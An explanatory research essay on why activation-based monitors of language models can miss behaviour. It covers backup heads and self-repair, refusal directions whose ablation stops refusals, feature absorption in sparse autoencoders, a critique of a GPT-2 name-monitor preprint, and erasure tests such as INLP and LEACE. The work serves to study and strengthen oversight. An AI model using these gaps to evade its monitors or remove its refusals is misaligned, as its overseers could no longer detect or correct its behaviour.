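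Developers can't reliably find backups by watching a model run normally. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component on any measure that examines components one at a time in the intact model. They therefore compare the effect of ablating each head before and after removing the name movers. This comparison picked out the eight known backups with a ROC-AUC of 0.941, while the best standard method using only the intact model reached 0.665. The method did less well in twelve further tests where the backups weren't known in advance. Its ranking of heads agreed with the repair those heads actually performed in eleven of the tests, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

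Some behaviours may not have a compact backup. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for backups to the components that handle animacy, the distinction between living things and objects, in GPT-2 and three newer models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. After the researchers removed those components, the best replacement they found among the remaining ones recovered almost none of the model's performance. They note that their search could have missed a large, diffuse backup.

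### How much later layers restore

Researchers call this kind of compensation *self-repair*. To measure it, they compare two quantities. A component's *direct effect* is what its own output adds to the logit of the right answer. The *total effect* of removing it also includes the way later components respond. For a single attention head, Rushing and Nanda define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

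where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the answer's logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues measured self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced one layer's output at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. For layers in the middle of the model, later layers restored about 70% of the lost logit. Wang and colleagues had guessed that backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a model. The Chinchilla model was trained without dropout, so its self-repair must have another cause.

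Rushing and Nanda removed individual attention heads rather than whole layers, and used ordinary text rather than factual prompts. They found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but its strength varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes later components restored more than the head had contributed, so removing the head improved the prediction.

At least three things contribute to self-repair. First, another component does more of the same work, as the backup name movers do. In one of McGrath's examples, ablating attention layer 18 increased attention layer 20's contribution.

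The second is a reduction in *erasure*. Later components often lower the logit of an answer that earlier ones have raised. If an early component adds 1 to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7 in response, the net effect is 0.3. Removing the early component also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 rather than 1. This counts as self-repair of 0.7, although no other component has taken over the early component's role.

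The third is *normalisation*. Before computing the logits, the model divides its final vector by a measure of the vector's size. Removing a component tends to shrink the vector, and the division then scales up everything that is left. Rushing and Nanda write the resulting change as

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the sizes before and after the removal. Suppose the logit was 15, the head contributed 0.5, and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The change is 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21, so normalisation alone appears to repair more than half of the damage. Rushing and Nanda estimate that it accounts for perhaps 30% of self-repair, though they regard this figure as rough.

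More recent work finds all three effects but suggests that their size depends on the model. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the right name in the Mary-and-John task. The rest of the model restored 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from other components contributing more, 0.32 from weaker suppression of the right answer, and the remaining 0.14 or so from normalisation.

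They then compared six models from the Pythia family, which differ in size but were trained on the same data. In each model, they ablated enough heads to remove 0.5 logits of direct contribution. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, restored about 0.55 logits, ending slightly higher than before. The largest, with 12 billion, lost 0.38 logits. This is partly because the small model normally suppresses its leading answer by about 1.1 logits, compared with 0.2 in the large one, so it has more suppression to release. Meta's OPT family showed the same trend.

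Results from GPT-2 small may therefore lead us to overestimate how well larger models repair themselves. But size can't be the only factor, since McGrath's 7-billion-parameter model restored 70%. That study used factual recall and removed whole layers, and nobody has run the two experiments under the same conditions. The largest Pythia model is also small by current standards.

### Whether backups really switch on

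In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that "backup" components, despite their name, usually don't wait for a failure before they start working. They point out that an ablation tests a signal at only one altered strength, so it can't distinguish a component that switches on from one that responds gradually.

They asked four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried over half of the effect on the verdict. The team varied the signal in these neurons, using a scale on which $\lambda = 1$ is its normal value, 0 is neutral and −1 is the value for the opposite verdict. They found that the contribution of a later component $r$ roughly follows a straight line:

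$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

A component with $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -3$ contributes −2 in the intact model, so it works against the verdict. It contributes −0.5 with the signal at half strength and +1 with the signal neutral. The component responds to the signal throughout, but a researcher who tested only the intact model and a full ablation would think that a backup had switched on.

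Of the 81 later directions the team examined, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The lines also predicted the results at intermediate strengths that the team had left out of the fit. But the team chose these directions because they promote or suppress words about truth and falsity, so the 68 out of 81 is weak evidence of how common the pattern is in general. On the Mary-and-John task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads the team could test followed the same law, all with negative slopes.

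If Ahmad and colleagues are right, backup and alternative pathways are less distinct than they seem. Signals vary in strength on ordinary inputs, and a component that responds gradually will respond to a naturally weak signal just as it does to an ablated one. The behaviour could then persist, without any intervention, on inputs where the monitored signal falls below the monitor's threshold. The study didn't test this, but the possibility is a reason not to assume that backups matter only in experiments.

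Layers also counteract one another when nobody intervenes. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers write into the residual stream. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of what the previous layer had written. The cosine similarity between the two contributions averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models didn't show this cancellation, so it can't explain the backup name movers in GPT-2.

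Patrawala and colleagues suggest that each layer produces candidate features and the next layer filters out the unsuitable ones. This would mostly cause false alarms in a monitor, because a probe or SAE feature at one layer could detect a candidate that is about to be filtered out. They think this process may help explain why SAE features often activate on text that doesn't fit their descriptions.

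### One refusal direction or several

Chat models are trained to refuse harmful requests, and researchers disagree about how many directions in a model's activations control this. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Andy Arditi and colleagues (2024) found a direction in each of 13 open chat models by subtracting the mean activation on harmless instructions from the mean on harmful ones. Removing it largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

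In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger and colleagues looked for whole regions of activation space in which every direction has these effects. The regions take the form of *cones*:

$$r = \sum_i \lambda_i b_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

where the directions $b_i$ are at right angles to one another. A cone with two dimensions contains $b_1$, $b_2$ and everything between them. The team sampled 256 directions from each cone and measured how often the model complied with harmful requests when they ablated each one. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They also report directions that are independent in a stricter sense, in that ablating one leaves the other's activity largely unchanged.

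These findings are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Arditi's team showed that one direction is enough to control refusal, which doesn't rule out the others that Wollschläger's team found. Wollschläger's team didn't show that the model uses different directions for different requests. If ablating any one of several directions stops most refusals, the others can't produce those refusals on their own. The directions are then more like necessary parts of one pathway than alternative pathways, and a monitor on any one of them might detect most refusals. A search for a second pathway would examine the refusals that remain after each ablation.

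A developer is more likely to want to detect harmful requests than refusals, and might use the refusal direction to do so. This is risky even if refusal has only one pathway. A jailbreak succeeds when the model doesn't refuse, so the refusal signal may be weak on the harmful requests that the model answers.

### One task, several mechanisms

The clearest evidence for alternative pathways comes from experiments that compare how a model handles different examples of one task. These experiments use *circuits*, which are subsets of a model's components and connections that can perform the task. Researchers usually judge a circuit by its *faithfulness*:

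$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(G) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ measures performance, $G$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit with everything outside it ablated, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit that performs as well as the full model scores 1.

Wang and colleagues had already pointed out a weakness of this measure. If a model runs two identical circuits and needs only one to succeed, either is perfectly faithful on its own, and a researcher who finds one has no reason to look for the other. The team therefore also removed the same heads from their circuit and the full model and compared the effects. The effects were similar when the heads were chosen at random or by type. But a deliberate search found sets of heads whose removal affected the circuit and the model very differently, by up to 87% of the original logit difference. Even in this closely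 studied case, the model had ways of doing the task that the circuit didn't include.

Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, show that a faithful circuit can also contain more than one mechanism. They mixed two tasks in equal parts and ran a standard circuit-finding method on the mixture as if it were one task. The tasks were addition and entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then names the object in a given box. The results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct were as follows.

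| Examples used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The addition and entity-binding circuits each fail on the other's task, so the model evidently does the two tasks differently. The third circuit does well on both, and its connections show that it combines two mechanisms, which its scores alone do not show. It shares 15% of its connections with only the addition circuit, 55% with only the entity-binding circuit, 28% with both and 2% with neither.

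A probe can mislead its developer in a similar way. If the training set contains two forms of deception that produce different signals, the probe may learn both signals and score well on both forms. Those scores don't show that it has found a general signal of deception that would also catch a third form.

Averaging over a dataset can also hide a rare mechanism. Suppose a connection has an importance of 1 on 5% of examples and 0 on the rest. Its average importance is 0.05, so it ranks below a connection with an importance of 0.1 on every example. A method that keeps only the highest-ranked connections could drop the first one, even though the model relies on it heavily in 5% of examples.

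Rai and colleagues then looked for different mechanisms within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing things like the sentence structure or the number of people mentioned, and found a circuit for each variant. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants to see whether each circuit remained faithful on the other variant. Both circuits remained faithful in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7.

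Some of the failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for retrieving the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on questions about the first object but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Testing only the first kind of question would not have revealed this drop. Variation doesn't always matter, though. When the task was to continue a repeated sequence, circuits transferred in both directions for all nine pairs.

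A monitor may still work where a circuit fails to transfer. In the typical pair among the seven where neither circuit transferred, 45% of the connections found in either circuit appeared in both, and a probe might find a signal in that shared part. These results show that different mechanisms are common enough to test for, but not what share of cases a monitor would miss.

Finding the groups automatically is harder. Rai and colleagues clustered examples by which connections mattered for each one, without using the variant labels. In all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the clusters largely separated the two variants. For the other pairs, the circuits from these clusters often showed no clearer division than circuits from random groups. A developer could use such clusters to suggest case families, but a lack of clear clusters isn't evidence that there is only one mechanism.

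Other researchers have also found several mechanisms in simple tasks. According to work that Rai and colleagues cite, models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb rather than one algorithm, and recall facts by adding up contributions from several independent mechanisms. The arithmetic rules may be alternative pathways, if different sums use different rules, while the recall mechanisms work in parallel. All these tasks have short, easily checked answers. Deception or help with a cyberattack can take many more forms, so it would be surprising if each had only one pathway, but the experiments on simple tasks don't show how many to expect.

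### Features that go silent

A monitor built on a sparse autoencoder can miss cases even when the model uses the same pathway every time, because of how the autoencoder divides activations into features. In *feature splitting*, a concept that has one feature in a small dictionary has several in a larger one. For example, a "mathematics" feature might become separate features for algebra and geometry. A monitor that reads only the algebra feature would miss geometry, but a developer who notices the split can add the geometry feature.

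*Feature absorption* is harder to notice. David Chanin and colleagues (2024) described it in *A is for Absorption*, where they studied features for a word's first letter. A feature that seems to mean "starts with S" might be active on most words that do, but inactive on a particular one, such as "short", because the autoencoder has a separate feature for "short" that has absorbed the first-letter information.

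The training objective encourages this. Recall that an autoencoder pays a price for the total amount of features it uses. Suppose the model represents "starts with S" by a direction $u$ and the word "short" by a direction $v$, both of length 1 and at right angles, so that the activation for "short" is $u + v$. The autoencoder can rebuild it in two ways:

- It can use 1 unit of an S feature with direction $u$ and 1 unit of a "short" feature with direction $v$, for a total of 2.
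- It can use a single "short" feature with direction $(u + v)/\sqrt{2}$. This takes $\sqrt{2}$ units, for a total of 1.41.

Both rebuild the activation exactly, but the second has a lower sparsity penalty, so training favours it. The S feature is then 0 on "short" but still works on other words. If "short" makes up 10% of the S words in some text, a monitor on the S feature has a recall of at most 90% at any threshold above zero.

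Similarly, a feature for explosive chemicals might not activate on nitroglycerine if that word is common enough to have its own feature. A developer can't find this problem by reading the passages that activate the feature most, because those never include the passages it misses. The developer has to start from labelled examples and look for the ones where the feature is off. Training a different autoencoder may not help much, since Chanin and colleagues found that changing the autoencoder's size or sparsity didn't eliminate absorption.

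A dense probe can avoid this problem because it reads the original activation. In the example, a probe with direction $u$ gives "short" a score of $u \cdot (u + v) = 1$, the same as for any other S word. Absorption may partly explain why Smith's team found that no single SAE feature could separate harmful requests from harmless ones, although a dense probe could. If a dense probe at the same layer detects a case that the SAE feature misses, the activation still contains usable information about the behaviour, and the developer should look for features that have split off from the SAE feature or absorbed it. If the probe misses it too, the model may have used another pathway.

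## Monitoring name predictions in GPT-2 small, worked through

In a May 2026 preprint, independent researcher Munigety identifies a set of features in GPT-2 small on the Mary-and-John task, builds a monitor from them, and estimates its cost. He concludes that such a monitor would silently miss cases where the model predicts a name through another pathway. That may be true, but his experiments don't show it.

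### Ten features with perfect scores

All the prompts have the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", filled in from lists of 16 names, seven places and seven objects. On the test prompts, the model always gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one, by 3.73 on average.

Munigety trained a sparse autoencoder on 2,000 of these prompts. Its input is the residual stream at layer 9 on the last token, where the model is about to produce the name. The dictionary has 1,024 features, a third more than the 768 numbers in an activation, though the paper calls this a fourfold expansion. About 87 features are active on a typical prompt, and the autoencoder reproduces 99.8% of the variance in the activations. Each of the 16 names has at least one feature (feature 622 for Mary) whose activation averages 30 to 52 when that name is the right answer and 0 to 7 when it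 is the name that occurs twice.

A monitor can flag the model as predicting "Mary" whenever feature 622 exceeds a threshold. Ten monitors of this kind were each tested on 50 prompts where the feature's name was the answer and 200 where it wasn't. All ten had a ROC-AUC of 1.00.

The negatives made this test easy, because none of them contained the name. A program that searched the prompt for the word "Mary" would also have scored 1.00. Harder negatives would mention Mary twice, so that the answer is the other name. Most of the features would probably still do well, given their average activations. The Dan feature is the most doubtful, since it is only 5.3 times as active when Dan is the answer as when he isn't.

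The test also can't show whether features such as 622 track the name the model predicted or the name it should have predicted, because the model was always right and the two names were always the same. The difference matters if the monitor is supposed to catch mistakes.

### What the ablations removed

Ablating one of the ten features lowered the logit difference by 0.67 on average when that feature's own name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. Munigety then ablated several features at once.

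| Features ablated | Average logit difference | Right name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

He takes the last row as evidence that the network has redundant pathways for the task. But accuracy was already 98.4% after one ablation and didn't fall further. One error in 64 prompts would give that figure.

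The ten most selective features also belong to ten different names, so ablating Tom's and Jane's features does almost nothing when the answer is Mary. If ablating each feature lowers the right name's lead by 0.67 logits for one name in sixteen, ablating all ten should lower the average lead by 10 × 0.67 / 16 = 0.42 logits. The measured drop was 0.39. The experiment therefore removed at most about one relevant feature per prompt. Subtracting 0.67 from a lead of 3.71 leaves the right name about 21 times as probable as the wrong one, so the model would have stayed accurate with or without a second pathway.

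The variance figures have a similar problem. The fifteen features together explain 30.7% of the variance in the activations, compared with 99.7% for the whole dictionary, and Munigety warns that a monitor built on them would capture only a small part of what the activation encodes. But 30.7% is not low, because only about one of the fifteen should be strongly active on any given prompt, and the single most active feature on each prompt, whichever it is, explains 25%. Much of the remaining variance probably concerns the place, the object and the sentence structure, which a name monitor doesn't need.

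Even a better ablation would partly measure the autoencoder rather than the model. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ablated features that respond to a single word, in models of up to 9 billion parameters. Ablating one lowered that word's logit in 178 of 208 combinations of layer and dictionary. But when they applied different families of autoencoder to the same model, features from some families mattered much more than others. With one family, LlamaScope, the word returned to within a factor of two of its original rank 96% to 98% of the time. So a finding that the model can do without a feature may not hold for another dictionary, and Munigety's dictionary is small and trained on a single kind of sentence.

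### New names and new wording

Munigety next tried eight names that the autoencoder had never seen. The model still got every prompt right, but none of the ten original features was the most active for any of the new names. Feature 103 was the most active for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate; feature 179 for Lucy and Emma; and feature 181 for Peter and Paul.

This is the closest the study comes to showing a silent miss. A developer who watched only the original ten features might get little or no signal when the model predicts "Anna". The cause would be the autoencoder's dictionary rather than a different pathway, since the same attention heads were responsible for the prediction in all of the study's altered settings. Training the autoencoder on more names might fix this.

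The shared features are also less informative. Feature 103, for example, can't distinguish Anna from Mark. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) suggests that such sharing could arise if the model represents a name as a large feature for gender plus a small correction for the particular name. Features 179 and 181 fit that idea, but feature 103 doesn't, because it covers two women's names and two men's.

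He also changed the wording of the prompts. In one test he replaced the places and objects with new ones. In another he rephrased the sentence, so that Mary and John "arrived at" the store and "it was John who handed" over the drink. The false positive rates below are averages over five features.

| Prompts | Logit difference | ROC-AUC | False positive rate | Drop from ablating the name's feature |
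|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.73 | 1.00 | 1% | 0.89 |
| New places and objects | 3.47 | 1.00 | 3% | 0.79 |
| Reworded sentence | 3.22 | 1.00 | 4% | 0.42 |

On the reworded prompts, the features were nearly as active as before, but ablating them had less than half the effect. Munigety concludes that *detection robustness* (the feature still accompanies the behaviour when the inputs change) and *causal robustness* (removing the feature still has the same effect) are separate properties. This is the paper's most useful result for building monitors, because a monitor needs only detection robustness. A developer who judged these monitors by their ablation effects would have thought they were failing on the reworded prompts, even though they still separated the two classes perfectly. Suppressing a feature to stop the model from predicting a name would require causal robustness as well.

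The size of the decline is uncertain. The average drop on the original wording is 0.89 here but was 0.67 in the earlier test, so the decline is 53% measured from the first figure and 37% from the second. Results for individual features vary even more. Ablating Sid's feature caused a drop of 0.34 logits in one measurement on the original wording and 0.85 in another.

This noise also weakens his claim that the most selective features matter least to the output. The correlation is −0.56, but with only ten features, one at least that strong would arise by chance about one time in eleven. The paper says that the three most selective features have the three smallest effects, but in its table the third smallest effect belongs to Dan's feature, which is the least selective of the ten.

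### What the monitor would cost

To put a price on the monitor, Munigety imagines a system that drafts replies to customers and sometimes addresses the wrong person. A flag sends the draft to a senior agent for review. The expected cost per query is

$$\text{cost} = p\,(1 - \text{recall})\,c_{\text{miss}} + (1 - p)\,\text{FPR}\;c_{\text{alarm}}$$

where $p$ is the share of drafts with an error and FPR is the false positive rate. He assumes that 2% of drafts contain an error, that a missed error costs \$50 and that reviewing a correct draft costs \$0.42. Without a monitor, 1,000 queries contain 20 errors and cost \$1,000. With the best threshold he found, the monitor has a recall of 0.99 and a false positive rate of 0.00, and the cost falls to \$8.96.

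If there are no false alarms, the whole \$8.96 comes from misses, so the monitor misses 0.9% of errors. But according to the paper, the monitor would pay for itself as long as a miss cost at least \$0.05, whereas with no false alarms it would pay for itself if a miss cost anything at all. The \$0.05 implies a false positive rate of about 0.24%, which rounds to 0.00 and accounts for about \$1 of the \$8.96.

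The recall figure is a much bigger problem because the formula requires the share of *errors* that the monitor flags, but the positive cases in the test were correct predictions. The 0.99 therefore only measures how often the monitor detects that the model is predicting a particular name. A set of these monitors covering every name would flag nearly every draft, right or wrong. The unnecessary reviews would cost about \$408 per 1,000 queries, compared with \$412 for having the agent review everything.

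To find errors, the operator would have to compare the predicted name with the right one. Munigety's second monitor, a hand-written program that parses the sentence, could supply the right name. But the operator could then compare that name with the model's output and wouldn't need the feature.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, looked for features that accompany real errors by the same model on the same task. They had the model write its answer, which is a stricter test than checking which of the two names has the higher logit, because some other word can have a higher logit than both. The model was right on 79.7% of 300 prompts.

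The feature that differed most between failures and successes is labeled "cryptographic keys". It was active on 42 of the 61 failures and 3 of the 239 successes, which gives a recall of 69% and a false positive rate of 1.3%. At Munigety's prices and error rate, a monitor with that performance would cost about \$317 per 1,000 queries.

Even that depends on which objects the prompts mention. The feature was active only when the object in the sentence was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of those 45 prompts. The feature was off in the other 19 failures, so the monitor would catch no failures on traffic that never mentioned keys. The feature also didn't seem to cause the failures, since ablating it on the prompts about keys lowered accuracy slightly, from 6.7% to 4.4%. A linear classifier on the whole activation predicted failure better than the feature did, with a ROC-AUC of 0.929 against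 0.839.

### When both monitors must agree

Munigety also combines the feature monitor with the parsing program in two ways. AND flags a draft only when both monitors flag it, and OR flags it when at least one does. The cost formula implies that AND is a poor choice when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, although Munigety writes that it does best in that case. AND catches only the errors that both monitors catch, so its recall is never higher than the feature monitor's, and recall matters more as misses become more serious.

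For example, suppose the feature monitor catches 99% of errors with no false alarms, and the parsing program independently gives the wrong verdict on 5% of drafts. The cost per 1,000 queries is then:

| Cost of one miss | Feature monitor alone | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$5 | \$1 | \$6 | \$21 |
| \$50 | \$10 | \$60 | \$21 |
| \$500 | \$100 | \$595 | \$26 |

OR becomes the cheapest once a miss costs more than about \$108. AND is never the cheapest in this example because the feature monitor has no false alarms to remove. It can be the cheapest when false alarms are common and expensive compared with misses. The paper is inconsistent on this point, since one of its figure captions correctly says that OR catches more errors when the cost of misses dominates.

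### Whether the monitor would miss cases silently

Munigety argues that because the model can predict "Mary" without feature 622, a monitor on that feature would silently miss some "Mary" predictions. But the ablation shows only what the model does when the feature is removed. A silent miss requires the feature to be inactive without any intervention, and he didn't observe this. In his test with varied places, objects and sentence orders, all ten features were active every time their name was the answer. Any other pathways could operate in parallel with the feature, which would cause no misses.

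The test doesn't rule out silent misses either. If the feature were inactive on 6% of such prompts, it would still be active on all 50 positives in about one test in twenty. More importantly, the prompts were all variations on one kind of sentence, so the test doesn't measure misses on other kinds.

Some of the model's resilience may not come from a second pathway. Munigety identifies head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) as a backup name mover because patching in its output gave a recovery of −0.54. A recovery of 1 means the patch fully restores the answer from the original run, so a negative recovery means the head pushes against that answer. A dormant backup should have a recovery close to zero. Wang and colleagues, whose circuit he is reproducing, class 10.7 as a *negative name mover*, a head that lowers the logit of the name it attends to, and don't include it among their eight backups.

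The confusion is understandable, because head 10.7 began to favour the right name after Wang and colleagues removed the name movers. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains most of what this head does. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's logit. It therefore contributes to self-repair by suppressing the name less. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair on this task to 10.7 and one other negative head. A head that mainly suppresses a name can help the model keep predicting it after an ablation, but is unlikely to produce the name on its own, so it gives little reason to expect silent misses.

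### An experiment that could settle it

The direct test leaves the model unchanged. A researcher would collect many prompts on which the model writes "Mary", choosing ones where it plausibly produces the name in different ways, such as copying it from a repeated list, recalling it as the answer to a factual question, or completing a nursery rhyme. The labels come from the model's output, so they don't depend on the feature. The researcher would then count how often the feature is below the monitor's threshold.

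If the feature is often inactive, Munigety's conclusion is right, and patching could show whether the cause is a different pathway or a gap in the dictionary. If it is active throughout a large and varied set, the conclusion is much less plausible. The test would need an autoencoder trained on ordinary text, such as the public one with 24,576 features that Moghadasi and Ghaderi used.

The set should also include prompts that the model gets wrong. Wang and colleagues found that mentioning the right name a second time, as in "Mary had a good day", is an easy way to produce them. The model then gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 23.4% of prompts, compared with 0.7% normally. If Mary's feature is active when the model is about to write "John", the feature tracks something other than the model's prediction. A thousand of these prompts would also provide over 200 real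 errors for estimating the recall in the cost formula.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, ran a similar test on a much larger scale, using Google's Gemma 2 2B. For each feature, they gave a language model examples of text that activates it, asked for similar text, and measured how often the feature was active on the results. Of 1,347 features that looked highly interpretable, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Poorly generated text does not explain these failures, because people who compared a sample of them with the original examples rated 79% indistinguishable, close to the 83% for texts that did activate the feature.

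A feature with a clear meaning can therefore be inactive on text that fits that meaning, even when nothing has been ablated. But this method starts from text that already activates the feature, so it may miss forms of the behaviour that never activate it.

### What a model this small can tell us

GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, far fewer than any model a developer would now deploy. Its main advantage here is that the behaviour is a single word, so the output shows whether the monitor was right. Nobody needs this particular monitor for the same reason, but using it to check whether a method of testing monitors works takes little computation. Munigety's experiments took about twenty minutes on an ordinary processor.

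A small model can also show that an inference is unsafe. If a feature can lose much of its causal effect in GPT-2 small and still detect every case, then a developer can't assume that a weak ablation effect means a weak monitor in a larger model. But GPT-2 small can't provide a miss rate for another model. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, the next size up, Wang and colleagues found that some of the heads that directly affected its answer didn't attend to the names in the same way as those in GPT-2 small.

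## Testing coverage by removing the monitored signal

A developer can imitate a silent miss by removing the monitored signal and checking whether the behaviour still occurs. This can reveal pathways that test scores don't. But most such experiments can't show that the monitor misses anything, because the model may use those pathways only when someone has removed the signal. The most informative experiments use cases that the monitor has already missed.

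### Ablating the monitored direction

The developer starts with prompts on which the model produced the behaviour, judged by its output. The next step is to scale the probe's weights to a vector $\hat{w}$ of length 1 and remove that direction from every activation at the monitored layer:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

The later layers then run on $h'$, and the developer counts how often the behaviour still occurs. If the model's word choice is partly random, the developer should also rerun the prompts without the ablation, since some answers will change from run to run anyway.

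Almost any change to a model's activations does some harm, so the effect of removing the probe's direction needs to be compared with the effect of removing random directions. *Refit the Probe* (2026) describes an experiment that used 200 random directions. Removing the probe's direction lowered accuracy more than removing any of them did. If the probe's direction were no different from a random one, this would happen about once in 201 tries.

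This comparison can be too easy, because a random direction usually carries very little of the activation. Suppose an activation has 4,096 numbers and a length of 128. A random direction typically carries about 128/√4096 = 2 units of it, while the monitored direction might carry 20. A fairer comparison subtracts the same 20 units along a random direction $\hat{u}$:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{u}$$

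If this also stops the behaviour, the original ablation may have shown only that a change of that size damages the model.

The developer also has to decide what to put in place of the signal. The first formula sets it to zero, but it could be set to any value $c$:

$$h' = h + (c - h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

*Mean ablation* replaces the signal with its average over a reference set of prompts, and *resample ablation* replaces it with its value on another prompt. For example, suppose the signal is about 10 on harmful requests, 2 on ordinary chat and 6 on legitimate security questions, and the harmless prompts are half chat and half security questions.

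| Ablation | Value of $c$ | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Lower than on any real prompt |
| Mean over harmless prompts | 4 | Falls between the two groups, so no real prompt has it |
| Resample from harmless prompts | 2 or 6 | Depends on the draw, so the developer has to average over several |
| Mean over harmful prompts | 10 | Leaves the signal in place |

Zero is an arbitrary replacement value, since nothing makes it neutral for the model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) raises this objection to its own use of zero ablation and repeats the main experiments with mean ablation. Mean and resample ablation can instead remove too little, as the last row of the table shows. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that they delete only the information that varies across the reference prompts, so whatever is constant remains. Wang and colleagues therefore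 averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. An average over the usual Mary-and-John sentences would have kept the information that one name occurs twice, which the model needs for the task.

An ablation that pushes activations outside their normal range can make a behaviour seem to depend on the signal when it doesn't. For example, if the model starts writing gibberish, a classifier for bomb recipes will no longer flag its outputs. The developer should read some of the outputs and run the same ablation on harmless prompts, which the model should still answer normally.

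If the behaviour becomes much rarer and the random changes have little effect, the model uses the monitored direction on those prompts. If the behaviour persists, the result is harder to interpret, because another pathway may have been active all along or self-repair may have compensated for the removal. The activation may also contain the same information in other directions, or the model may never have used that information.

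### Erasing the signal and training a new probe

The developer can train a new probe on the ablated activations to check whether the information is still there. In the pretrained models that *Refit the Probe* examined, the information survived the removal of the first probe's direction. A small loss of accuracy after such an ablation doesn't show that the model can do without the information, because the ablation removed little of it.

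Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, built a method on repeating this step, which they called *iterative nullspace projection* (INLP). It trains a linear probe, removes the probe's direction, trains another probe on what remains, and continues until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common class. For a yes-or-no property, the activation after $m$ rounds is

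$$h' = P_m \cdots P_2 P_1 h, \qquad P_i = I - \hat{w}_i \hat{w}_i^{\top}$$

where $\hat{w}_i$ is the direction of the $i$-th probe and multiplying by $P_i$ removes it. The team tried INLP on word embeddings, where a linear classifier could at first separate words associated with men from words associated with women with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, because INLP removes only what a linear probe can read.

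A single process can produce a signal that several probes can detect, so a successful round doesn't by itself show that there is another pathway. Suppose one process adds 2 to both numbers of a two-number activation whenever the model is about to misbehave. Each number also has random noise, with a standard deviation of 1 for the first and 2 for the second. The best linear probe relies mostly on the less noisy number, and its direction is (4, 1). After the developer removes that direction, a new probe still has a ROC-AUC of 0.70, even though there is only one process.

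Removing (1, 1), the direction in which the process moves the average, would have left no signal for a linear probe to detect. The same can happen with real data. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022), a single projection based on the class averages blocked linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP.

Belrose and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, proved a general version of this result. If two classes have the same average activation, no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess, as measured by any convex loss (a family that includes the loss used to train logistic probes). The converse also holds, so equal averages are exactly what an eraser has to achieve. LEACE achieves them with the smallest possible change to the activations. For two classes, its formula reduces to

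$$h' = h - \frac{v \cdot (h - \mu)}{v \cdot \delta}\,\delta, \qquad v = \Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference between the class averages, $\mu$ is the overall average, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers in the activation vary together. In the example, with equally many cases of each class, $\delta$ is (2, 2) and $v$ points along (4, 1). LEACE uses the best probe's direction to measure the signal, then subtracts the signal along the direction in which the process moves the activation. After the subtraction, both class averages are (1, 1).

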